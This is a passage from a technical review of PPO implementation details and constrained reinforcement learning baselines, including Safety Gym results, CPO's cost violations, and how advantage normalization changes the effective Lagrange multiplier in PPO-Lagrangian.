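Dividing advantages by their standard deviation is close to such a rescaling. With 64 normally distributed advantages, the estimated deviation fluctuates by about 9% from one minibatch to the next. It may drift much further over a whole run, but Adam can follow a slow drift because its average of squared gradients, at the usual setting, covers only about the last 1,000 gradient steps, or three iterations. Subtracting the mean should also change little if the critic is accurate, since advantages average about zero under the policy that collected the data.

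In TRPO, the cancellation is exact. Doubling the gradient g doubles the direction x but also halves the permitted multiple $\sqrt{2\delta/x^{\mathsf T}Fx}$, so the proposed step stays the same.

The argument fails if the loss contains another term that doesn't scale with the advantages. Dividing the advantages by 10 then gives that term ten times as much relative weight, and Adam can't undo this because it works only on the combined gradient. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied actions, is such a term, but the base configuration had none. A cost term can cause the same problem.

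It also fails if the scale changes faster than Adam's averages can follow. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a study of PPO for training language models, argues against normalization because it inflates the small advantages that remain when the policy is nearly optimal. Removing it left the training reward about the same and improved results on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems held out for validation. Language-model training differs from robot control in many ways, so this is weak evidence about Humanoid or Hopper, but it shows that training runs with similar rewards can produce different validation results.

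### The first policy

Andrychowicz and colleagues were most surprised by how much the results depended on the initial policy, before any training. Making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller than usual raised the Humanoid score by 66%. The initial standard deviation of the actions also had a strong effect. Of the four values they tried (0.1, 0.5, the default of 1, and 2), 0.5 was best on every task except Hopper, which did better with a higher value.

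With larger weights in the last layer, the untrained network reacts arbitrarily to each observation, and the agent has to unlearn these reactions before it can improve.

The standard deviation matters partly because the simulated motors accept only commands between −1 and 1, and the default program clips anything outside that range. With a mean of zero, 5% of commands fall outside the range at a standard deviation of 0.5, 32% at 1, and 62% at 2. Commands of 1.5 and 3 have the same effect on the robot, but the learning algorithm treats them as different actions, which adds noise. Smaller initial actions may also keep the robot upright for longer. Squashing actions with a tanh function instead of clipping them raised the HalfCheetah score by 30%, and Andrychowicz and colleagues think this improvement may also come mostly from smaller initial actions.

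Other aspects of initialization mattered much less. Five of the seven schemes for drawing the initial weights, including the orthogonal one in Baselines, performed about equally well, and the scale of the critic's last layer had little effect.

### Agreements and disagreements with the earlier ablation

The table compares these results with those of Engstrom and colleagues.

| Detail | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
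|---|---|---|
| Reward or value scale | Reward scaling necessary for the highest rewards | Value normalization crucial on two tasks, slightly helpful on two, harmful on Walker2d |
| Initialization | Necessary for the highest rewards | Small last policy layer important, weight scheme mostly unimportant |
| Learning-rate annealing | Necessary for the highest rewards | 15% gain on Ant, very small gains on three tasks |
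| Value clipping | Not among the necessary details | Harmful at every threshold |
| Observation normalization | No separate test | Crucial except on Hopper |
| Gradient clipping | No separate test | Small gain, threshold unimportant |
| Tanh activations | No separate test | Best of six activation functions |
| Advantage normalization | Not on their list | Little effect |

The two studies' results for initialization are compatible. Engstrom and colleagues switched the orthogonal scheme and the layer scales on and off together, so the small initial weights in the last policy layer may have produced most of the gain they saw.

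The first row compares two different operations. Reward scaling changes the critic's targets and the advantages, while value normalization changes only the numbers the critic has to predict. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest value clipping as another reason for the conflict on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues used it in half of their configurations, and reward scaling makes the clipping less restrictive.

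The two studies disagree most clearly about learning-rate annealing. Lowering the learning rate shortens the steps late in training, when the policy is already good and noisy updates are more likely to damage it, so most of the benefit should appear near the end of a run. Engstrom and colleagues compared final rewards, but Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged rewards over the whole run, which dilutes a late gain.

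An independent experiment fits this explanation. *The Successful Ingredients of Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2021) tests seven details in PyBullet, another physics simulator, with each one switched on at random in half of the runs. On average, annealing improved returns after 10 million steps by 30.7%, nearly as much as observation normalization (34.3%), while advantage normalization lowered them at least slightly. However, these figures average over a grid of learning rates, not just the best configurations. Annealing can compensate for a learning rate that starts too high, so some of its 30.7% gain may be a substitute for tuning.

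For a constrained baseline, a published estimate of the effect of annealing therefore applies only to experiments with a similar score and a similar amount of tuning.

### Higher scores or more tuning

In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) examined whether the normalization methods in PPO improve results in general or only when researchers tune the algorithm separately for each task.

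They ran PPO without normalization and six variants with one method each on five tasks in Brax, a physics simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). For every variant, they tried 625 combinations of four hyperparameters: two learning rates, the weight of an entropy bonus and κ. With 200 runs per combination and task, the experiment took more than 4.3 million runs. After rescaling the scores so that tasks are comparable, they defined

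$$\text{sensitivity}=\underbrace{\frac1{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{tuned for each task}}-\underbrace{\max_h\frac1{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{best single setting}},$$

where Γ(e,h) is the score of setting h on task e and |𝓔| is the number of tasks. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 on HalfCheetah and 0.2 on Swimmer, and another scores 0.7 on both. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.85, the best single setting gives 0.7, and the sensitivity is 0.15.

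No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. Normalizing advantages per minibatch raised the tuned score more than it raised sensitivity. By the definition above, the score of the best single setting must also have risen, so the gain did not come from tuning alone. Two other ways of scaling advantages, both from the DreamerV3 algorithm, raised sensitivity more than they raised the tuned score. The score of their best single setting therefore fell, so they are useful only to someone who tunes for each task.

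The gain from per-minibatch normalization seems to contradict Andrychowicz and colleagues, who saw little effect. The entropy bonus may explain the difference. Adkins and colleagues included one in every run, with weights from 0.001 to 10, so the scale of the advantages determined how much the bonus counted. Adam cannot cancel a rescaling in this case. Adkins and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their simulator and networks also differed from those Andrychowicz and colleagues used.

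The findings on observation normalization are harder to reconcile. Andrychowicz and colleagues had called it crucial, but Adkins and colleagues found a negligible effect on the tuned score and perhaps slightly lower sensitivity. This may be because they did not include Humanoid, where the gain in *NASDAQ* was by far the largest. Their much wider search over learning rates may also have compensated for badly scaled observations.

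Sensitivity matters for comparisons between papers because researchers often tune their own algorithm but run the baselines with default settings. A baseline that depends heavily on tuning will then look worse than it is.

### Thousands of parallel environments

Nobody seems to have repeated the full sweep of Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2025 or 2026, although researchers now train such agents differently. The sweep used at most 256 parallel environments, while GPU simulators now run thousands. On some tasks, scores fell sharply as the number of environments rose from 64 to 256.

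Parallel environments are the first item in the ICLR Blog Track's list of 37 PPO details. (Besides the 22 core and continuous-control details, the list has nine for Atari games, five for networks with memory and one for actions with several discrete parts.) According to the post, using more environments may require more samples, but training time is the better measure. Brax, for example, can train a usable agent in a minute with 2,048 environments and 20-step rollouts. Training time is a good measure for simulated tasks where only the final policy matters, but a weaker one if hazard contacts during training matter too, because twice as many samples at the same contact rate mean twice as many contacts.

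Recent GPU experiments follow only some of the sweep's recommendations. *Crazyflow* (2026), which introduces a drone simulator, trains PPO with 2,048 environments and an initial standard deviation of about 0.37, in line with the advice to start low. *PolicyFlow* (2026) lists PPO settings for IsaacLab, a GPU robot simulator, with 4,096 environments. They include value clipping at 0.2, which hurt performance in the sweep, and a learning rate that adapts to a KL target of 0.01 instead of falling on a fixed schedule. Neither paper tests these choices one by one, so neither shows which settings work best.

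The most important limitation for constrained baselines is that none of these ablations had a cost limit. Value normalization helped on HalfCheetah but hurt on Walker2d, and it might likewise help the reward critic but hurt the cost critic in the same program. An initial standard deviation of 0.5 may be good for learning to walk, but none of these studies measured how it affects early violations.

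*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) does include a cost limit. It covers CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CRPO, which switches between increasing reward and reducing cost. On a navigation task called Goal, training with about 8,000 environments gave rewards comparable to those of the standard setup, satisfied the constraint better and took much less time. Its ablations cover the length of the data fragments, the number of environments and extra terms that tighten the constraint, but not normalization, initialization or annealing.

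## OpenAI's Safety Gym baselines

In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym together with safety-starter-agents, the code that Ray and colleagues used for their benchmark. It contains PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. These algorithms share most of their code, so the benchmark gives a fairly clean comparison of ways to handle cost. Its results contradict those of the 2017 study that introduced CPO, which used different code and tasks.

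### Eighteen tasks with a cost limit

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point is a small robot that turns and drives, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. In Goal, the robot moves to a series of target positions. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push, it moves a box to a target. Each of the nine combinations has a version with nothing to avoid, one with some unsafe elements (level 1) and one with many (level 2). Levels 1 and 2 together give 18 constrained tasks. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorize a safe route.

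Every episode lasts 1,000 steps. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, such as entering a hazard, hitting a moving object or pressing the wrong button. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25, so a robot may act unsafely in 2.5% of its steps. They trained Point and Car agents for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 333 updates. They trained Doggo agents for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000. They ran each algorithm with three seeds per task.

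To average over tasks with different scales, Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

$$\text{return}=\frac{J_R}{J_R^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \text{violation}=\frac{\max(0,\,J_C-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\,J_C^{\text{PPO}}-d)} .$$

Suppose PPO ends training with a cost of 75, which is 50 above the limit of 25. An algorithm with a cost of 50 then has a violation of 0.5, and one with a cost of 20 has a violation of 0. Costs below the limit don't offset costs above it, so an algorithm whose runs fluctuate around 25 gets a small positive violation even if its average cost is exactly 25.

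This normalization makes every score depend on how PPO is implemented. If a better learning rate raised PPO's return on one task by 20%, the normalized returns of all the other algorithms on that task would fall by a sixth, even though their behaviour had not changed. Their ranking on that task would stay the same, but their ranking by average score across several tasks could change.

### Details in the shared program

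Ray and colleagues based their PPO on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching code for reinforcement learning, which relies on early stopping instead of the other restraints common in PPO implementations. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a summary of the repository, lists further differences from OpenAI Baselines. The following list combines these differences with the settings in the benchmark paper.

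| Detail | safety-starter-agents | OpenAI Baselines' PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Observation normalization | No | Yes |
| Reward normalization | No | Yes, by scaling |
| Value clipping | No | Yes |
| End of PPO's policy update | Early if the KL divergence grows too large | After ten passes |
| Hidden layers | 256 and 256 units | 64 and 64 units |
| Activation function | Tanh | Tanh |
| Steps per update | 30,000 or 60,000 | 2,048 |

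Only the activation function is the same. According to SourcePulse, the program prioritizes straightforward comparison between its algorithms over the best sample efficiency for any one of them. This makes sense for comparing a PPO step with a TRPO step. However, Engstrom and colleagues found that the Baselines details raised PPO's return on all three of their tasks, so PPO-Lagrangian may be weaker here than in a program built on Baselines.

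The lack of observation normalization probably does less harm in Safety Gym than on the MuJoCo walking tasks. Ray and colleagues designed the sensors to give small values, ideally with mean zero and between −1 and 1. For example, they represented angles by their sine and cosine. They later found that some readings still became large and suggested, without testing it, that shifting and scaling observations might help in practice.

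Early stopping gives PPO a rough equivalent of TRPO's KL check, but it only prevents further gradient steps once the divergence is too large and doesn't undo the step that exceeded the limit.

The benchmark paper also omits the learning rates, the initial standard deviation of the actions, the factor κ in the advantage estimates, and whether the program normalizes the reward and cost advantages. The developers started from Spinning Up, but they tuned by hand and may have changed its values. In OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo*, the default learning rates are 0.0003 for the policy and 0.001 for the critic, with κ = 0.97 and a KL target of 0.01. Unlike Baselines, this function has no setting for lowering the learning rate during training. OpenAI's documentation for Spinning Up's TRPO lists the same critic learning rate and κ, with a KL bound of 0.01, so the Spinning Up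 versions of PPO and TRPO differ mainly in their policy steps.

Spinning Up's PPO also normalizes advantages once over the whole batch, whereas Baselines normalizes them within each minibatch. Spinning Up has no cost signal, so its code doesn't show how to treat cost advantages. Developers of a constrained version have to decide whether to divide these by their own standard deviation, which changes how heavily a given λ weights cost relative to reward.

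The initial standard deviation of the actions had a strong effect in Andrychowicz and colleagues' sweep. It may matter even more in Safety Gym, because noisier actions may change how often an untrained robot touches hazards, and those contacts count towards the cost rate.

### CPO breaks the limit

The table shows normalized return and violation at the end of training, in that order.

| Algorithm | All 18 tasks | Point | Car | Doggo |
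|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 / 1.132 | 1.436 / 0.975 | 1.158 / 0.909 | 0.688 / 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 / 0.026 | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.000 / 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 / 0.018 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 / 0.593 | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

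CPO collected more than twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian, but its cost was far above the limit, so the extra return doesn't count in its favour. The two Lagrangian methods' violations are small enough that they could come largely from fluctuations around the limit. Both methods were also safer than CPO during training, with cost rates relative to PPO of 0.245 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian, compared with 0.646 for CPO.

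CPO partly limited cost. It takes TRPO-style steps, so TRPO is the natural comparison, and CPO's violation was about half as large. On Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO but by less than TRPO.

The Lagrangian methods satisfied the constraint on Doggo but earned almost no reward. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO controlled the same robot well, so the difficulty was learning to walk under a cost limit.

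CPO's average violation score was 0.757 on the level 1 tasks and 0.428 on the level 2 tasks, where there was more to avoid, but it could still have exceeded the cost limit by more on level 2. If PPO's cost were 60 on a level 1 task and 200 on a level 2 task, these scores would correspond to about 26 and 75 unsafe steps above the limit.

The benchmark also compares the PPO and TRPO updates under a cost limit. On Point, TRPO-Lagrangian had a 62% higher return than PPO-Lagrangian and a smaller violation. TRPO's return was also 44% higher than PPO's without a constraint, so much of the difference probably comes from the underlying algorithm. On Car, however, TRPO's 16% lead without a constraint disappeared under the cost limit, so an advantage on the unconstrained task doesn't always carry over. The smaller differences are uncertain because each task had only three seeds and the tables give no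 confidence intervals. CPO's failure to meet the cost limit is much clearer, because its violation was several times that of either Lagrangian method for every robot at both levels.

### CPO's success in 2017

Achiam and colleagues had tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, part of the rewarded route lies outside the permitted strip. In Gather, the agent receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained a point mass and a four-legged robot on both tasks and a humanoid on Circle only, with five seeds for the point mass and ten for the others.

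The baseline, called primal-dual optimization (PDO), was a form of TRPO-Lagrangian with the same KL bound and line search as CPO. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at the limit with the point mass. PDO often overcorrected or undercorrected.

However, Achiam and colleagues also wrote that PDO usually satisfied the constraint in the end. They objected mainly to its violations during training, while the table above describes the end of training, so the results for the Lagrangian methods are less contradictory than they first appear. CPO's results changed more, from near the limit at the end of training in 2017 to far above it in 2019. The Lagrangian methods also have better cost rates in Safety Gym, and these cover all of training, so the different measures do not explain the reversal.

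### What changed between the studies

Almost everything except the name of the algorithm changed.

| | Achiam and colleagues | Ray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Circle, Gather | Goal, Button, Push |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Full episode length | 15 to 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Full episodes per batch | 50 to about 3,300 | 30 or 60 |
| Program | Built on rllab | safety-starter-agents |
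| Hidden layers | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
| Cost signal | Cost plus predicted risk in four of five experiments | Cost only |
| Initial multiplier | 0 by default | Not in the paper |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.01, the better of two | Not in the paper |
| Other tuning | Same settings for all algorithms | By hand for each class of algorithm |

Ray and colleagues caution that their hand-tuning does not show the best possible performance of any class of algorithm. The tuning could have accidentally favoured some algorithms over others, but the shared settings in the earlier study may likewise have suited CPO better than PDO.

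### Harder tasks and approximation errors

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those on which CPO had succeeded. This is plausible, because the boundaries in Circle never move, whereas in Safety Gym the critics have to predict costs for a new layout in every episode. But the inference is partly circular, because Ray and colleagues use CPO's failure as evidence that the tasks are harder. Safety Gym includes a Circle task for debugging, modelled on the earlier one. Running CPO on it would have checked the inference directly, but Ray and colleagues left it out of the benchmark.

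CPO's theoretical guarantee doesn't rule out such failures. If an update solves CPO's optimization problem exactly, the cost of the new policy is at most

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With the 2017 settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the second term is about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. The discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 200 when each step costs at most 1. An $\epsilon_C$ of only 0.04 therefore makes the guarantee weaker than this obvious maximum. CPO's success in 2017 must have come from approximations that happened to work well on those tasks, because the bound was too loose to ensure it.

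Sampling noise may have contributed. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7, compared with 3 for the 200 full episodes per batch in the four-legged Circle experiment. The noise should affect CPO more than the Lagrangian methods, whose multiplier accumulates information from many batches. But noise alone would push the cost to both sides of the limit, so it doesn't easily explain why CPO stayed far above it.

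A steady excess is more consistent with a steady error, such as cost advantages that make CPO expect larger reductions than it gets. TRPO-Lagrangian can compensate for such an error because its multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit. CPO does not accumulate past violations in this way, so it can repeat the same mistake at every update. This argument follows from the two update rules, and neither study tested it. It also leaves open whether the error came from the difficulty of the tasks or from how the program estimates and scales cost.

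### The missing risk predictor

Ray and colleagues left out the 2017 study's learned risk predictor, which had given the agents a safety margin. If the predictor adds a risk of 2 per episode to an agent's real cost, a limit of 10 on the sum leaves only 8 for the real cost.

However, Achiam and colleagues ran CPO without the predictor and found that it still nearly satisfied the constraint. The missing margin therefore can't explain a large violation on the old tasks, though it might matter more on harder ones. PDO had the same predictor in the 2017 comparison, so removing it did not disadvantage only CPO.

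### Estimating the cost advantage

Another possible cause is the factor κ in the cost advantages, which Achiam and colleagues set to 0.5 for their more complex robots. The weights in the advantage estimate sum to 1/(1 − γκ), a rough measure of how many steps the estimate uses. With γ = 0.995, the sum is about 2 steps for κ = 0.5, 12 for κ = 0.92 and 200 for κ = 1.

If safety-starter-agents also applied Spinning Up's defaults of γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.97 to costs, its cost advantages would draw on about 25 steps, compared with 2 in the 2017 setting. But 12 steps had worked nearly as well as 2, and 25 is only about twice that. The longer horizon may have made CPO's cost estimates noisier, but on its own it seems too small a change to explain the reversal.

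### A better Lagrangian baseline

The multiplier's settings could explain why the Lagrangian methods looked better in 2019. A learning rate above 0.01 might have improved PDO further. The learning rate η also multiplies the excess cost in raw units, so the same η raises the multiplier λ much more slowly in the point-mass version of Gather than it would in Safety Gym. At η = 0.01, an excess of 50 unsafe steps raises λ by 0.5 per update. In Gather, where the limit is 0.1 bombs per episode, an excess of half a bomb raises λ by only 0.005. Because an apple is worth 10, the multiplier may take hundreds of updates to discourage the agent from hitting bombs on its way to apples.

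This explains only half of the reversal. A better multiplier can improve TRPO-Lagrangian, but it can't make CPO violate the limit, since CPO doesn't use that multiplier.

### No experiment isolates the code

Neither study shows how much of the reversal is due to differences in implementation. Measuring that would require running both implementations of CPO on the same tasks with the same settings, as Henderson and colleagues did for three implementations of TRPO. Ray and colleagues ran only the new implementation on the new tasks.

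The Safety Gym comparison of CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian keeps much of the code the same, including the network sizes and the lack of observation and reward normalization, so differences in those choices can't explain the gap between the two algorithms. But the algorithms may react differently to the same choice, and the code that computes CPO's update may contain details, or even a bug, that don't affect TRPO-Lagrangian.

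Achiam (2021) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that Safety Gym made it possible to find the limits of CPO. The evidence shows only that the CPO implementation in safety-starter-agents, with the settings Ray and colleagues chose, could not keep cost near 25 on these tasks. A paper that cites the benchmark as proof that CPO can't satisfy constraints overstates the result.

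The later *Bullet-Safety-Gym* merges environments from several earlier papers into one code base, so researchers can test whether an algorithm's rank depends on the task. They would still need a second implementation of the algorithm to measure the effect of the code. Safety-starter-agents would be awkward to use for this because it runs on TensorFlow 1 and, according to *OmniSafe* (2023), has had no maintenance since its release.

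## Advantage scaling in PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both merge two advantages into one before they update the policy. SafePO's documentation, which describes a library of constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, prints the code for this step. It computes

$$\hat A=\frac{\hat A_r-\lambda \hat A_c}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\hat A_r$ and $\hat A_c$ are the reward and cost advantages. The source code of PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe contains the same formula. The multiplier λ looks like the price of one unit of cost in units of reward, and it is, provided that both advantages still have their original units at this point. If the program has already divided one of them by its standard deviation, the price is different, but neither the formula nor the logged value of λ shows this.

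### The effective multiplier

Write $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ for the standard deviations of the two kinds of advantage in a batch. If the program divides each kind by its own standard deviation, the numerator becomes

$$\frac{\hat A_r}{\sigma_r}-\lambda\,\frac{\hat A_c}{\sigma_c}=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\Big(\hat A_r-\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_c}\,\hat A_c\Big).$$

The factor $1/\sigma_r$ scales reward and cost equally, so it doesn't affect the trade-off between them. Inside the brackets, one raw unit of cost weighs as much as $\lambda\sigma_r/\sigma_c$ raw units of reward, and this ratio is the effective multiplier. If only the reward advantages are normalized, the effective multiplier is $\lambda\sigma_r$. If the program combines the raw advantages before normalizing, it divides both by the same number, so the effective multiplier is still $\lambda$.

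Suppose $\sigma_r=2$, $\sigma_c=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, and a shortcut past a hazard has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 1. The last column of the table gives the reward advantage minus the effective multiplier times the cost advantage.

| What the program normalizes | Effective multiplier | In the example | Net value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | λ | 1 | 2 |
| Reward advantages only | λσ_r | 2 | 1 |
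| Reward and cost advantages separately | λσ_r/σ_c | 4 | −1 |
| The combined advantage | λ | 1 | 2 |

If the program normalizes both advantages separately, the update makes the shortcut less likely. In the other three cases, the same data and the same printed λ make it more likely. Normalization had little effect in Andrychowicz and colleagues' unconstrained sweep, but it can matter under a cost limit because it can change the balance between two objectives instead of rescaling a single one.

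Normalization also subtracts the mean, which has much less effect than the scaling. Adding a constant to every advantage does not change the expected policy gradient, because the action probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting the mean can have a small effect in PPO because it can change the sign of a sample's advantage, which determines which side of the clipping range applies.

Implementations also differ in whether they clip the reward and cost terms jointly or separately. OmniSafe passes the combined advantage to PPO's clipped objective, whereas *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) used a clipped objective for the cost analogous to the one for the reward. The two implementations have the same effective multiplier inside the clipping range but not outside it. For example, a sample with a reward advantage of 2, a cost advantage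 of 1 and λ = 1 has a combined advantage of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If its probability ratio has already risen to 1.3, beyond the clipping range, joint clipping stops the whole sample from contributing to the gradient because the combined advantage is positive. The usual form of separate clipping stops only the reward part, so the cost part still lowers the ratio.

### What the code and its documentation reveal

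OmniSafe's documentation lists separate switches for standardizing reward and cost advantages. A user can therefore choose any of the first three rows of the table, or standardize only the cost advantages, which gives λ/σ_c (2 in the example). Both switches are off by default in OmniSafe's buffer class, which stores the collected data, but an algorithm's configuration can turn them on.

The documentation describes the cost switch only as "whether to use standardized cost advantage", so it is unclear whether the code divides the cost advantages by $\sigma_c$ or only centres them. If it only centres them, a program with both switches on would have an effective multiplier of $\lambda\sigma_r$, which is half of $\lambda\sigma_r/\sigma_c$ in the example.

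Neither SafePO's documentation nor the Safety Gym paper describes what happens to the advantages before the line of code that merges them. Readers can't infer this from the algorithm's name either, because developers often rewrite the algorithm for a new framework. For example, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reimplements PPO-Lagrangian in JAX, a library for fast computation on GPUs. If a paper reports λ without the order of normalization, readers can't compare that λ with another paper's.

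An implementation can also combine reward and cost before estimating advantages, so that any later normalization affects both equally. CRAX includes a simple baseline, PPOCost, that does this by treating costs as negative rewards. Some earlier Lagrangian methods also trained a single critic on reward and weighted cost combined. Stooke and colleagues used separate critics because λ may change quickly, and each change would alter the values a single critic has to predict.

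### Dividing by 1 + λ

SafePO's formula divides reward and cost by the same number, so the denominator doesn't change the effective multiplier. Stooke and colleagues introduced this rescaling because a large λ can otherwise make the policy change too much in one update. With $u=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the combined advantage is $(1-u)\hat A_r-u\hat A_c$. At λ = 1, both advantages get a weight of one half. At λ = 4, the reward advantage gets a weight of 0.2 and the cost advantage gets 0.8.

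OmniSafe's source file gives the policy loss twice, once with the denominator and once without it. The difference hardly matters for TRPO-Lagrangian, because TRPO's proposed step doesn't depend on the length of the gradient. The line search isn't affected either, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change whether the objective has improved. The only exceptions are numerical. For example, a solver that stops at an absolute error threshold will stop earlier when the gradient is small.

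In PPO-Lagrangian, Adam absorbs most of the rescaling, but not in the following cases.

- **Other terms in the loss.** An entropy bonus gains relative weight, and so do the critics' losses when the policy and the critics share a network, as they did in Stooke and colleagues' experiments.
- **Gradient clipping.** A cap on the length of the gradient takes effect before Adam. Without the denominator, a high λ makes the gradient longer, so it reaches the cap more often.
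- **Very small gradients.** Once $\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ is no longer negligible, dividing the gradient shortens the step.
- **Sudden changes in λ.** Adam's average of squared gradients responds slowly, so a sudden increase in the gradient produces oversized steps.

The last effect can temporarily raise the step size to about five times its normal value. Suppose λ jumps and makes the undivided gradient ten times longer without changing its direction. With Adam's usual settings, the average of the gradient adjusts within a few dozen gradient steps, but the average of its square takes about a thousand, so the calculated step size peaks after 17 gradient steps. Dividing by 1 + λ largely prevents this.

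If the program normalizes the combined advantage, the denominator has no effect at all, because the division by the standard deviation cancels it.

### When violations become rare

The effective multiplier λσ_r/σ_c can change during training even if λ doesn't, because the standard deviations depend on the agent's behaviour. If a share p of all steps has a cost advantage of 1 and the rest have 0, then $\sigma_c=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table gives the effective multiplier for λ = 1 and $\sigma_r=2$ when the program normalizes both advantages.

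| Costly steps per 1,000 | σ_c | Effective multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 7 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 63 |

Real cost advantages should show the same tendency, though less clearly, because GAE spreads the effect of a contact over the steps before it. The penalty per contact is lowest when contacts are frequent, typically early in training, and rises as the robot becomes safer, which can make an already cautious robot more cautious.

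The Lagrange multiplier λ can counteract this, but only as fast as its step size allows. To keep the effective multiplier constant while costly steps fall from 25 to 5 per 1,000, λ has to fall from 1 to about 0.45. This takes 16 updates at 0.035 per update, the step size in SafePO's documentation. If the robot's behaviour changes faster than that, the robot will be too cautious until λ has fallen far enough.

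The problem is smaller when an agent's cost settles near a high limit. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, about 2.5% of the steps remain costly, so $\sigma_c$ doesn't shrink towards zero as it does when the limit is close to zero. Once a batch contains no violations, its cost advantages consist only of the cost critic's errors. Dividing these errors by their tiny standard deviation makes them as large as the normalized reward advantages, and at λ = 1 they get the same weight.

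This resembles the objection in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that normalization inflates the small advantages of a nearly optimal language model. The objection may apply even more to cost advantages, which can become uninformative once the agent reliably avoids hazards, long before it has learned to collect much reward.

However, the language-model evidence is mixed. Training on 1,460 problems that the initial model could already solve clearly improved performance on held-out problems. Training on about 40,300 problems gave only modest gains, probably because it had not fully converged. None of these experiments had a cost limit.

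Normalizing within each minibatch makes the problem worse. If 2.5% of all steps are costly and independent of each other, a random minibatch of 64 samples has a 20% chance of containing no costly step. At 0.5%, the chance is 73%. The standard deviation of the cost advantages can then differ greatly between minibatches of the same update, and so can the effective multiplier.

Normalizing only the reward advantages avoids division by a small $\sigma_c$, but the effective multiplier $\lambda\sigma_r$ still changes with the spread of the reward advantages. Combining the raw advantages before normalizing keeps the effective multiplier equal to $\lambda$ throughout training.

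### Why the multiplier does not simply absorb the scale

One could argue that advantage scaling doesn't matter because λ adapts to it. If an agent needs an effective multiplier of 4 to meet its cost limit, λ will rise to 4 without normalization, but only to 1 with both advantages normalized, as in the first example. The final policy will be the same.

This is correct if the standard deviations stay constant and training lasts long enough. But until then, the scale affects how quickly the penalty rises. In SafePO's documentation, λ starts at 0.001 and is updated by Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. While the cost exceeds the limit by a fairly steady amount, Adam raises λ by about 0.035 per update, whether the excess is 5 or 50. OmniSafe's source code updates λ before the policy, so the new penalty takes effect immediately.

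To estimate the effect of the delay, suppose that training uses 20,000 steps per update and 10 million steps in total, as in an example in OmniSafe's documentation. That makes 500 updates, each with 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. Suppose also that the robot starts with 75 costly steps per episode against a limit of 25, and that the excess falls linearly to zero as the effective multiplier rises to 4.

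| What the program normalizes | λ needed | Updates | Share of training | Costly steps above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 115 | 23% | about 57,500 |
| Reward advantages only | 2 | 58 | 12% | about 29,000 |
| Reward and cost advantages separately | 1 | 29 | 6% | about 14,500 |

These hypothetical numbers illustrate how two programs can produce the same final policy but have very different cost rates. A reader could easily attribute the difference to the algorithm.

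Normalization therefore acts like a hidden change to the multiplier's settings, since multiplying the effective multiplier by 4 has the same effect as multiplying both the initial λ and its learning rate by 4. It can also make overshooting more likely. If an effective multiplier of 1 is enough, the program that normalizes both advantages reaches it after 8 updates, but each further update adds 0.14 instead of 0.035.

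A high initial λ avoids the slow start, but λ can then stay too high for much of the run. If it starts at 10 and the right value is 1, it takes about 257 of the run's 500 updates to come down at 0.035 per update. From 100, it would take more than 2,800. While λ is too high, the robot would probably commit few violations and learn little. An initial λ of 10 also means an effective multiplier of 10 in one program and 40 in another, so copying the value from a paper doesn't reproduce the paper's starting point.

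### Experiments with rescaled rewards

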